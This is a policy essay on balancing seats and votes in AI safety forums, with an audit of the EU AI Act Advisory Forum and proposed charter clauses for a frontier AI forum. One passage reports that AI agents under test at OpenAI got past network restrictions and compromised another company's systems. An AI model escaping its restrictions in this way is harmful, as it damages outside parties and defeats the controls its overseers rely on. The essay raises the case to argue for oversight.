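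Preparation matters more as votes at the ILO become rarer, because consensus favours people who know what the others will accept and can propose wording on the spot. Louis relied on interviews and historical records, so her work explains how insiders think influence operates but can't measure that influence.

For an AI forum with a fixed budget, two worker members with a full-time researcher and paid preparation time could influence outcomes more than four with neither, unless the two extra votes would give workers a blocking minority.

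### Signs of influence

A critic usually can't measure whether a forum has made AI safer, but can check whether a group has changed the forum's decisions.

| Sign | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda items proposed | Who proposed each item and whether members discussed it | Staff may put it last on a long agenda |
| Amendments accepted | Each group's proposals and the wording finally adopted | Minor corrections count the same as major changes |
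| Reasons given for rejection | Whether the reply answers the argument made | A standard letter can look like a reason |
| Dissents published | Who disagreed, why, and any response from the decision-maker | Silence may mean agreement or pressure |

Sorting amendments by whether they strengthen, weaken or clarify a rule, as the study of comments on private standards did, can show differences in influence that acceptance rates miss. Suppose worker members propose 20 amendments in a year and the forum accepts eight, while industry members propose ten and the forum accepts four. Both groups succeed 40% of the time. But if seven of the workers' eight accepted amendments only clarify wording, and three of industry's four extend a deadline for reporting incidents, industry has changed the rules far more.

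Unanimous decisions are especially hard to interpret. German supervisory boards decide most things unanimously, which could mean that worker members have little to add or that managers drop unpopular plans before the meeting. Comparing the first draft with the final one, and asking who requested each change, gives a better idea of worker members' influence than counting dissents. Members who expect to lose may also stop proposing anything, so a fall in the number of proposals a group makes deserves as much attention as a fall in its success rate.

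A forum could also ask its members privately, once a year, which decisions they think they influenced. A 2013 European survey asked worker representatives in companies how far they had influenced the latest major decision. Reported influence was near the lowest in Finland and near the highest in Germany, in line with representatives' legal powers in each country. But judging by the Finnish results on productivity and layoffs, representatives may underestimate what they achieve by passing on information.

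The resources that support a worker seat are easier to verify. Nichols and colleagues suggest looking at training, paid time for representatives' duties, and whether a safety committee has financial powers.

### What does not transfer to a public AI forum

German board members must put the company's interests before those of whoever elected them, which is part of the reason worker and shareholder representatives cooperate, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. A union official on an AI forum has no such duty to AI developers. Unions and developers also have fewer interests in common, because a company's workers lose their jobs if it fails, while a nurses' union may be content to see a particular AI product fail. Open conflict is therefore likely to be more common on a public forum than on a company board, even with the same division of seats.

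Another difference is that a supervisory board can dismiss executives, whereas many forums can only advise. German worker directors usually also sit on a works council, which has legal rights over matters such as working hours and safety. In industries where works councils were common, Jäger and colleagues found that board seats were associated with about 3% to 4% higher pay, though the statistical evidence was weak. Forum members have no similar second body to turn to if the forum ignores them.

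Safety committee members work beside the machine they are discussing and can see the next morning whether a manager has fixed the guard. Few members of an AI safety forum can check so directly. Those outside the companies depend on what developers and testers choose to disclose about frontier models, so the forum would need inspection reports or confidential witnesses to get similar information.

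The company studies measure effects on workers and owners. They don't show whether safety improved for customers or neighbours, whom an AI forum's public-interest members are meant to protect. A company could reach a deal that keeps jobs and pleases investors, and still release an unsafe product.

Finally, a forum would have to judge itself by things that happen more often than disasters, such as how many days outside testers get with a model and how quickly developers fix the faults that their own staff report. Serious workplace injuries were rare enough that many British sites recorded none in a year, which made the estimates fragile even with more than 400 sites to compare. A country may have only one AI safety forum, and the worst failures it hopes to prevent may never have happened.

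## Checking the balance of an existing body: the EU AI Act Advisory Forum

The EU AI Act created an Advisory Forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states' governments. The Forum first met in June 2026, so it is too early to count the amendments each group has won. But to check whether its membership is balanced, a critic can already compare the legal rule with the list of members, then look at when those members could take part and how they vote.

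### The rule in Article 67

Article 67 of the Act requires the Forum as a whole to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Within the commercial part, it must also balance small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and other companies, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 67 Advisory Forum*. Article 67 sets no percentage for either balance.

With only two categories, the first requirement most naturally means roughly half the seats for each, but the Commission could call a 60–40 split balanced without contradicting the article. EU legislators have set numerical shares elsewhere. Their 2013 fisheries regulation gives the fishing industry 60% of the seats on each Fisheries Advisory Council and other interests 40%. *A Wide Net?* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports Transparency International EU's analysis of who sits on all eleven councils. Anyone auditing those councils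 can start from the legal shares. The AI Forum has no such figure, so its critics have to choose a standard and defend it.

The Forum's powers are modest. It may write opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and it must publish an annual report. Its firmest right is that the Commission must consult it before asking Europe's standards bodies to write a standard under the Act, and when drafting its own technical requirements, according to *The Advisory Forum* (2026), a Future of Life Institute overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that follows an official standard can generally presume it complies with the law, so the Forum's advice on these requests could affect what thousands of companies have to do.

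### From 700 applicants to 174 members

The Commission took applications for the unpaid seats from 17 July to 14 September 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). On 1 June 2026 it announced the appointment of 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, or slightly under one in four. Members serve a two-year term that can be renewed once.

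The Forum has five permanent members in addition to the 174 (FRA, 2026): the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency (ENISA), and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A critic who cites a percentage of members therefore has to state whether it is out of 174 or 179.

The European Commission said in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had also aimed for gender balance, geographical balance and a good mix of expertise, including specialists in general-purpose AI and in the industries the Act covers. A forum could meet all of these aims and still consist entirely of companies. The aims can also conflict with the balance that Article 67 requires. The only Czech member, Lukáš Benzl, chairs the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence and said he would represent its members, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu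 Unie k AI Actu*. His seat helps the geographical balance but probably also adds to the commercial side.

The Commission could choose only from the people who applied, and *Article 67* (European Commission) required it to pick those with "recognised expertise in the field of AI". That condition favours organisations that build or sell AI over, say, a patients' group whose knowledge comes only from its members' experiences.

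The number of applications from each type of applicant would show how far the Commission's choices affected the Forum's balance. If 100 of 700 applications came from non-profits and 36 of those succeeded, their success rate would be 36%, compared with 23% for everyone else, and the Commission would have favoured non-profits. If 200 came from non-profits, the rates would be 18% and 28%, and the Commission would have favoured the other applicants. The Commission had good reason to publish this breakdown with the appointments, given its long dispute with the European Parliament over company-dominated expert groups.

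### What 36 non-profits amount to

*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), counts 36 of the 174 members, or 20.7%, as representing organisations registered as non-profit. Including the five permanent members in the total lowers the share to 20.1%. ECNL is a campaign group, and ECNL's Karolina Iwańska has a seat on the Forum.

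| Yardstick | Non-profit seats needed | Seats missing |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of 174 | 58 | 22 |
| 40% of 174, the fisheries share | 70 | 34 |
| Half of 174 | 87 | 51 |
| One-third, if the other 138 members all stay | 69 of 207 | 33 |
| Half, if the other 138 members all stay | 138 of 276 | 102 |

The last two rows matter because the Commission would find it easier to add members than to dismiss any. If the 138 members who aren't from non-profits all stay, non-profits need 69 seats out of a new total of 207 to hold a third. Raising their number from 36 to 58 would give them 58 of 196 seats, or just under 30%.

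ECNL concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest, even though the Act requires balance. The figure strongly suggests that such groups are a small minority, but it doesn't prove that the Commission broke Article 67, which requires a balance between commercial interests and *all* non-commercial ones, including universities and public research institutes. Assuming all 36 non-profits are non-commercial, the two sides would be equal if 51 of the other 138 members (37%) were also non-commercial. This is possible in a body that recruited from academia as well as industry.

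### Recoding the members

A trade association, like the Frontier Model Forum, can be non-profit because of the limits on what it may do with its surplus, yet not be non-commercial, because it serves commercial interests. DigitalEurope, for instance, is legally a Belgian non-profit association, and its members include Google and Microsoft. According to Lupa.cz, both companies also have their own seats on the Advisory Forum, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

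Universities cause the opposite problem. Many are public bodies that would not be registered as non-profits, although most of their work is non-commercial. The number of registered non-profits can therefore be higher than the number of public-interest groups and lower than the number of non-commercial members.

The difference could be large. If nine of the 36 were trade associations and 40 of the other 138 were academics, public-interest groups would hold 27 seats (15.5%) and non-commercial members as a whole would hold 67 (38.5%). A campaigner could accurately cite the first figure and a Commission official the second.

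To settle the matter, a critic needs the full list of members, which the Commission keeps in its public register of expert groups together with the Forum's terms of reference. Each organisation's entry in the EU's lobbying register then helps to show who funds it and what interests it represents. The most useful question for each member is who pays for the organisation's work and who can tell its representative what to say. Applied to some members who have announced their seats or whom the press has named, it gives these results:

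| Member | Suggested code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalEurope, the German industry federation BDI, the carmakers' association ACEA | Commercial | Businesses fund and direct them |
| Eurosmart, which represents digital security companies | Commercial | Same reason |
| Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence | Commercial, unless its member list shows otherwise | Benzl promised to bring in the experience of companies, but also of schools and public offices |
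| EcoVadis, a company that rates suppliers' sustainability | Commercial | It sells ratings to businesses, whatever good they do |
| TECNALIA, a Spanish applied research centre | Depends on its income | It could earn most of its money from companies or from public grants |
| ECNL and Open Future | Public interest, subject to a check on donors | They campaign on rights and open access to knowledge |

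National AI associations need to be coded with particular care because there are several of them. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) announced that member associations of that network had joined the Advisory Forum. Some such associations may have universities and public agencies as members, but if companies pay most of the fees, it is safer to code the association as commercial.

TECNALIA, a research centre, is harder to classify. TECNALIA (2026) announced that one of its people had joined the Forum and another had joined the Act's Scientific Panel. One reasonable rule would count a research centre as commercial if it earns more than half its income from company contracts. The critic should choose the cut-off before looking at the accounts, to avoid picking one that gives the expected answer.

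The second test in Article 67, of balance between SMEs and other companies, needs the same care. The EU defines an SME as having fewer than 250 staff and also limits its turnover or assets. The term "start-up" has no such limits, and people still call Mistral AI one although it is far too big to be an SME. A company with only 30 employees may also fall outside the definition if it belongs to a larger group.

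Trade unions should be counted as a separate category. A recital (an explanatory note at the front of the Act) lists "civil society, including the social partners" among the Forum's members. In EU usage, the social partners are both unions and employers' federations. A count that follows this wording could include employers' lobbies in civil society and show substantial civil society representation even if the Forum had no unions. The Commission's announcement groups members under academia, civil society and industry, and ECNL's count gives one total for all non-profits, so neither shows how many seats workers have.

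The five permanent members are best left out of both sides and reported separately. FRA and ENISA are public agencies. The standards bodies are not businesses, but companies supply many of the people who write their standards. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) reports a finding by campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory that 55% of the 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI came from business. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that these committees make political choices, such as what counts as bias, behind closed doors. The 55% figure covers people who draft standards, and the officials who represent CEN and CENELEC on the Forum may think differently. But those officials have an institutional interest, because the Forum advises on requests that the Commission then sends to their organisations.

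Two people should code the list separately and publish it with their disagreements marked. If they disagree about 15 of the 174 members, the non-commercial share could vary by almost nine percentage points, so a range would be more accurate than a single figure. They should also keep a dated copy of the list, because members will resign and the Commission will replace them.

### Nine months without a forum

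Members can't influence decisions that the Commission makes before appointing them, however balanced the list is. A timeline is the quickest way to find such decisions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | Applications open |
| 14 September 2025 | Applications close |
| 29 April 2026 | 30 organisations and five researchers complain about the delay |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission announces the 174 members |
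| 19 June 2026 | First meeting, held online |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the AI Act, known as the Omnibus, take effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office and national authorities begin enforcing the Act |
| 16 November 2026 | The members elect co-chairs and adopt their rules |

The selection took eight and a half months. ECNL (2026) and the other signatories told the head of the AI Office in a letter that they had asked several times for a timetable without getting enough information. They said that discussions about banned uses of AI, which systems count as high-risk, and duties to protect fundamental rights took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. Outsiders with contacts in Brussels could contribute, but groups that work with disabled people or migrants often lack such contacts.

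ECNL's July account lists the guidelines on banned uses, the guidelines on high-risk systems and the Omnibus as work that went ahead without the Forum. But the Commission published guidelines on banned uses in February 2025, five months before it invited applications to the Forum, so the slow selection can only have affected later work on those guidelines.

The Omnibus is the most serious case, because it changed the law. Among other things, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Forum had met only once by the time the amendments took effect, five weeks earlier, which was far too late to advise on them. The Commission discussed them with outsiders in what it called "Reality Checks", but EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) says a small group of mostly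 industry representatives took part. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was one of the signatories and isn't neutral. An attendance list for those sessions would be better evidence.

The signatories also welcomed the Commission's occasional consultations with public-interest groups, so those groups weren't shut out completely. But they complained that occasional meetings are hard to plan for. Unlike Google, which can wait, a charity can't easily raise money for someone to fill its unpaid seat without knowing whether the seat starts in January or June.

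The Commission moved much faster when it wanted advice on building frontier AI in Europe. It closed applications for an expert forum of developers, investors and other industry people on 12 March 2026 and scheduled the first meeting for 23 April, six weeks later, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The Advisory Forum process took six times as long. Some of that difference was to be expected, but it is hardly all explained by the fact that inviting people to an online event is easier than appointing a permanent body with a legal duty of balance.

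### Co-chairs and voting rules since June

Under Article 67, the Forum's members set its rules of procedure and choose two co-chairs according to the same standard of balance. They did both on 16 November. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes one co-chair as representing the Forum's non-commercial views and the other its commercial views. The first is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter. The second is Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells a predictive analytics platform.

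This even split in leadership is the clearest balance anywhere in the Forum. If registered non-profits' share of seats is close to that of the whole non-commercial side, that side has half the leadership with far less than half the seats. The election also brought some access to the AI Board. Two days later, leaders of the Forum and the Scientific Panel met the Board to discuss how the three bodies could work together, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

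The co-chairs hold office for two years, until November 2028. The members' first terms end earlier, around June 2028, and the Commission appoints members. A co-chair may therefore need the Commission to renew her membership to finish her term, which is a reason for some caution about how independent the position is.

The Commission's announcement says the new rules cover decision-making, but doesn't give the share of votes needed to adopt an opinion. This table gives the sums for different possible thresholds, assuming that all 174 appointed members vote and the permanent members don't.

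| Share needed to adopt an opinion | Votes needed | Can the other 138 adopt it without any of the 36 non-profits? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 88 | Yes, with 50 votes to spare |
| Two-thirds | 116 | Yes, with 22 to spare |
| Four-fifths | 140 | No |

The 138 won't really vote as a bloc, since they presumably include academics who often agree with the rights groups. But the 36 can't block anything alone unless the voting threshold is close to 80%. The Commission's standard rules for expert groups aim for consensus, fall back on a simple majority, and let members who disagree attach their reasons. If the Forum's rules are similar, the right to attach a dissent may be worth more to the rights groups than their votes, because the Commission doesn't have to follow the majority's advice. A critic should also check who declares a consensus, because a co-chair could easily overlook a few objections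 in a meeting of more than 170 people.

Such a large group can't draft a text together, so most of the writing will probably happen in smaller groups. The European Commission expects members to work in thematic subgroups as well as in full meetings. In a subgroup of 20 that mirrored the Forum, four members would come from registered non-profits. If two of them didn't have time to attend, the non-profits' share of those present would fall from 20% to 11%. Each subgroup therefore needs its own count of members from each category, based on attendance records as well as the membership list.

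At the November meeting, the AI Office presented topics on which it wanted advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. An organisation with one delegate had to pick one topic. Google could in principle have attended one discussion while DigitalEurope attended the other, so the recoding should also record which companies belong to which associations.

The AI Office proposed the topics because the Forum writes its opinions at the request of the Commission or the Board. Members also discussed their future work, so they may be able to suggest requests.

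An early test of the members' influence may come soon. Uuk reported that by 24 November the Commission was inviting comments on a draft template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect people's fundamental rights. The AI Office wrote the draft with help from FRA, and comments are due by 15 January 2027. The template matters a good deal to the groups behind the 36 seats. If the Commission asks the Forum for an opinion before finishing it, critics can compare the draft with the final version and see whose suggestions the Commission adopted.

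## Drafting seat rules for a frontier AI safety forum

A country setting up a forum only for frontier models could avoid the kind of arguments that arose over the EU's Advisory Forum by fixing the seats and votes before anyone applied. Its drafters could borrow many rules from the labour bodies described earlier, but those bodies mostly cover industries with many employers, familiar dangers and slow change.

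### Why frontier AI is harder than wages or workplace safety

Very few companies build frontier models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects a self-regulatory body for such companies to have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000. Six industry seats could therefore give half the companies a place on the forum, and each industry member could predict how a rule would affect their own company and its main rivals. But outsiders can also watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000.

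Ownership ties further reduce the number of independent companies. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a valuable stake in Anthropic, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Unlike a wage commission and its critics, who can read the same pay statistics, members of an AI forum often can't check a developer's claim about a model without seeing test results that the developer keeps secret, sometimes for good reason. California lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

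AI also changes faster than committees usually work. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) estimated that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year and that developers adjust their models almost weekly. If that rate held for the three years the ILO spent on its platform work convention, the cost of a capability would fall a thousandfold between choosing the subject and adopting the rule. Ball concludes that rules should apply to companies instead of particular models because companies change less quickly, and the same approach seems right for seats.

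The people at risk may have no connection to the developer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of a separate company, Hugging Face. No union at OpenAI could have represented Hugging Face's customers. The next victims might be in another country, where the forum's members have few contacts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

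### The competition-law problem

A frontier AI forum might discuss when rival companies should release their main products. Such discussions are highly suspect under competition law.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it. On 18 September four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They say the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Public support isn't obviously an agreement, and the plaintiffs will have to prove there was one.

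Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson was wary of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, because they could use the two together to keep challengers out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A forum with several constituencies would partly address his objection.

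Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected professional engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

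The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies discuss. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Courts would probably weigh joint safety testing in this way. A joint pause is riskier, because an agreement to produce less is a classic restraint of trade, and the American law that protects joint research excludes such agreements. Felstead would amend that law to allow temporary, reviewable pauses after specific dangers appear.

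Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. The agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share cybersecurity information. Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities resemble that information, while release dates and the pace of research are much more sensitive. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration in advance, and its antitrust chief has offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that has a concern. But agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs like those who sued in September.

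Two Supreme Court decisions show why a forum's division of seats matters. In 1988 the Court upheld a verdict against a producer of steel electrical conduit. Steel companies had recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic conduit, which lost by 394 to 390. In 2015 the Court refused to exempt North Carolina's dental board from antitrust law after the board tried to drive non-dentists out of teeth whitening. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats, and no state official supervised the board's decision. FTC staff later advised that members who compete in the market a board regulates can control the board through a veto as well as a majority.

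Keeping industry below a blocking minority makes a forum fairer and gives it some legal protection. The forum is safer still if it only recommends a pause and a regulator decides whether to order one. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask a government to act, and a company that obeys an order hasn't made a deal with its rivals.

### Published designs for AI bodies

California has already reserved seats for labour in an AI law. Senate Bill 53 creates a 14-member consortium with three seats for labour organisations, three for public-interest groups, four for universities and national laboratories, and four for technical experts. It reserves no seats for industry, but the list does not bar a company's engineer from serving as an expert. An earlier draft, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (California Legislature, 2025), listed only the types of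 member, so officials could have appointed one union representative and eight academics.

Fixed numbers are an improvement, but labour organisations don't choose who fills their seats. The Speaker of the State Assembly appoints the three labour members, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints the three public-interest members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints the other eight, who have a majority if they vote together.

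The consortium's task is also narrow. It designs a public computing cluster, reports by 1 January 2027 and then dissolves. Members receive expenses but no pay, and the section takes effect only if the state funds it. Safety reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the consortium. A different department reviews each year which companies count as frontier developers. It must consider input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It could also consult unions and consumer groups, though the law doesn't name them.

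The California Legislature's earlier bill, *SB 1047*, proposed a similar consortium and a Board of Frontier Models that would have had to approve some state regulations. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The later law kept the advisory body on computing but dropped the board with power over safety rules.

*The Last Vote*, a 2025 proposal to give stakeholders more power as risks rise, recognises expertise from seven groups: technical practitioners, academics, elected representatives, civil society, industry, affected communities and international partners. If each group had an equal vote, industry would hold 14%, but its real share could be 29% because many technical practitioners also work for AI companies. Workers have no category of their own and would presumably be represented through civil society or affected communities. *The Last Vote* acknowledges that it has no clear method for finding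 legitimate community representatives, which is a serious gap because the scheme may give them a veto.

In high-risk cases, community representatives could veto a release that needed the forum's approval, but industry could also veto a new restriction.

Ball would have a government commission license several private regulators instead of creating a single forum. Developers could choose a regulator or opt out. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. If the commission revoked a negligent regulator's licence, every company under that regulator would lose this protection, which should discourage companies from choosing the laxest one. Thomas doubts that this pressure would work in a specialised body with few members.

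The commission would include heads of government agencies and outside appointees, for instance from universities, but Ball reserves no places for workers or consumers. To keep the private regulators independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people with recent industry jobs from the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. The cap is useful for a forum's secretariat, since members often rely on the secretariat's drafts.

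Thomas would give every member company a board seat and add independent directors, under a new federal agency with the final say over rules. FINRA's supervisor currently requires FINRA's board to have a majority of independent directors. Under the same rule, an AI body with 12 member companies would need at least 13 independent directors, for a board of at least 25. Any seats for workers and consumers would have to come from the independent seats.

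*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, proposes two tracks for international AI summits. In the first, countries leading in AI would discuss the risks of advanced systems, with the leading laboratories as participants or observers. In the second, a wider group would discuss AI's benefits and effects on society. This could keep the technical talks manageable, but the people most worried about harm might end up in the track about benefits.

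| Design | Industry's place | Workers' place | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 consortium | None reserved | 3 of 14 seats | Recommends a public computing plan |
| *The Last Vote* | One of seven categories | No separate category | Rises with risk, up to a veto |
| Ball | Companies choose a licensed regulator | None reserved | Commission grants and revokes licences |
| Thomas | One board seat for each company | None reserved | Writes binding rules under an agency |
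| Velasco and colleagues | Participant or observer in the core track | None reserved | Shapes summit agendas and commitments |

None of these designs gives workers and public-interest groups fixed seats in a body with power over frontier safety rules. The following example combines these designs. Its forum recommends rules that a regulator may adopt.

### Illustration: a forum with 24 seats

Suppose a forum has six members each from industry, workers, public-interest groups and independent experts, and a proposal needs 16 of the 24 votes. Any three of these four groups can pass a proposal with two votes to spare. Blocking one takes nine votes, so no group can do it alone. Industry, for example, would need three members from other groups to join it.

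Suppose industry's share rises to eight seats, exactly one-third, leaving workers with six and the other two groups with five each. Industry still can't block a proposal alone, but it needs only one ally. The other groups together hold exactly the 16 votes needed to pass a proposal that industry opposes, so a single absence among them would defeat it. Treating the one-third ceiling as industry's normal share therefore removes most of the protection the ceiling was meant to provide.

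Leaving the six independents' seats empty causes a different problem, because the result then depends on whether the charter counts all seats or only filled ones.

| Membership | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Result if groups vote as blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from each group | 16 of 24 | 9 | Any three groups can pass a proposal |
| Industry 8, workers 6, others 5 each | 16 of 24 | 9 | Industry can block with one ally |
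| Six from each group, no independents | 16 of 18 | 3 | Any group can block alone |
| The same, with two-thirds of filled seats needed | 12 of 18 | 7 | Any two groups can pass a proposal |
| Industry 8, workers 6, public interest 5, no independents, two-thirds of filled seats needed | 13 of 19 | 7 | Industry can block alone |

Changing the vote threshold won't solve this. With three groups of six, two groups can pass a proposal if it needs 12 votes, and one group can block it if it needs 13. The only remedy is to keep all four groups participating.

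The example assumes that the members of each group vote together. This is least likely to be true of the independents, and perhaps of industry. A company that already runs expensive safety tests may want a rule that makes its rivals run them too.

### Clauses for the charter

The clauses below fit the 24-seat example. A lawyer would need to adapt them to the country and to whatever powers the regulator has.

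> *Seats and nomination.* Each constituency has six seats. Eligible organisations nominate the industry, worker and public-interest members. The minister appoints each nominee within 30 days or publishes a reason that this charter allows. The legislature, the national science academy and the regulator each choose two independent members. One industry seat goes to a smaller developer. Companies linked by a stake of 20% or more share one seat.

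Under these rules, unlike in California's consortium, unions choose their own representatives, and no single official can fill the independent seats. The smaller developer's seat addresses Gomez's complaint. It also gives the forum a member who would notice if only the largest companies could afford to comply with a testing rule.

Accountants usually presume that a 20% stake brings significant influence. California's definition of an affiliate depends on control, so it might treat Microsoft and OpenAI as unrelated. If the forum used the 20% threshold, companies sharing a seat would have to coordinate even though they compete for customers. Letting them hold the seat in alternate years would avoid that.

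> *Vacancies.* Each constituency has three alternates, chosen in the same way as its members. An alternate fills an empty seat at once and serves out the term if no permanent member takes the seat within 60 days. To pass, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members in office. Recommendations that the forum adopts while any constituency has fewer than four members expire after six months.

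If vacant seats counted, an official who dislikes the forum could stop it by doing nothing, as happened to California's Fast Food Council. Counting only members in office prevents this, but it could let two groups pass a rule while a third is missing. The six-month limit on such rules gives the absent group a chance to reopen the question. Opponents of a rule might still delay an appointment to make the rule temporary, so the alternates take over without anyone's approval.

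> *Recusal.* If a decision concerns only one developer, no industry member votes on it. Other members with a disqualifying financial tie to that developer give their vote to an alternate. The developer may reply in writing before the vote.

A developer shouldn't judge its own model, and neither should its rivals, who might gain customers from a delay. If the charter still required 16 votes after the six industry members had left, any three of the remaining 18 could block a decision against the developer. The threshold should therefore fall to 12. The clause should also cover rules that are written in general terms but affect only one company, such as a rule that applies above a level of computing power nobody else has reached.

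This leaves nobody from industry to vote on some of the most technical questions. Industry members can still explain the evidence before the vote, and the regulator can reject a recommendation based on a misunderstanding of it.

> *Competition.* Industry members do not discuss prices, customers, research budgets or planned release dates with each other. They give this information only to the regulator. The forum makes recommendations, and no company promises a competitor that it will follow them.

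A competition lawyer should attend every meeting where industry members discuss their products, and stop the conversation if it strays. The forum could also ask the Justice Department, or its equivalent elsewhere, to review the clause before the first meeting. A review wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit, but it would show that the members had tried to stay within the law.

> *Confidential information.* A developer may withhold details that would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. It tells the forum what kind of detail it has withheld, why, and for how long. It keeps the full version for five years. A panel of two independent members, one worker member and one public-interest member reads the full version and reports whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion.

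The five-year rule and the duty to describe what is missing come from Senate Bill 53. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest that secrecy may cover the contents of safety decision records but never their existence. The panel has no industry member because a rival's employee can't forget what they have read. The other 20 members have to trust the four on the panel, so the panel should publish any internal disagreement.

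Members who work for a developer also need legal protection. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the appropriate people inside the company, but it doesn't name an advisory forum. The law that creates the forum should therefore say that an employee may give the forum the same information without punishment.

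> *Pay.* The regulator pays worker, public-interest and independent members for meetings and preparation. It also hires two technical advisers who work for them. Large developers cover the cost through a fee that the legislature sets.

Unpaid seats favour people whose employers already pay them to attend. Paying 18 members $600 a day for 60 days a year would cost $648,000. Six large developers sharing this cost equally would each owe $108,000, or about 0.02% of California's $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, a checker is independent if the company being checked neither pays nor directs them. A compulsory fee that passes through the regulator comes close to meeting this test, because no developer can withdraw its share after losing a vote.

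> *Review.* Every year the regulator publishes a list of frontier developers and a record of the forum's votes, vacancies and attendance. Every three years, reviewers who hold no seat recommend any changes to the constituencies, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

The list of frontier companies needs frequent updates because a new company could reach the frontier within months. Changing the number of seats that often would encourage members to spend their time campaigning for more. Sitting members may give evidence to the reviewers but shouldn't control the result.

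Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. The forum could use those figures in its annual report. If a developer releases a new model every eight weeks and a full check takes ten, a single team of testers falls two weeks further behind with each release. Adding seats to the forum won't reduce that delay, but adding testers or slowing the release schedule might.

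### A faster procedure for urgent risks

Even a well-run forum of 24 people could need weeks to read the evidence and vote. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A forum could have its four-member confidential-information panel handle these urgent incidents, since those members can already see the secret material.

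> *Urgent risks.* Within 48 hours of a warning, the panel may recommend that the regulator restrict a model. Three of the panel's four members must agree. The restriction ends after 21 days unless the full forum votes to renew it. The panel publishes its reasons as soon as it safely can.

Independents would hold half the votes on the panel, compared with a quarter in the full forum, and industry would have none. Workers and public-interest groups would each keep a quarter of the votes, but one person would have to speak for six. If the worker on the panel came from a developer's staff, nobody on the panel would know how a hospital depended on the model it wanted to switch off. The two independents could also block a restriction together, which no two members can do in the full forum.

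For these reasons the restriction should expire quickly. Nine members could then end it at renewal by refusing to vote yes, even if the danger remained. But if the restriction stayed in force until 16 members voted to lift it, nine members could extend a decision that three people had made. Expiry is the better default as long as the regulator can continue the restriction under its own powers and defend that choice in public.

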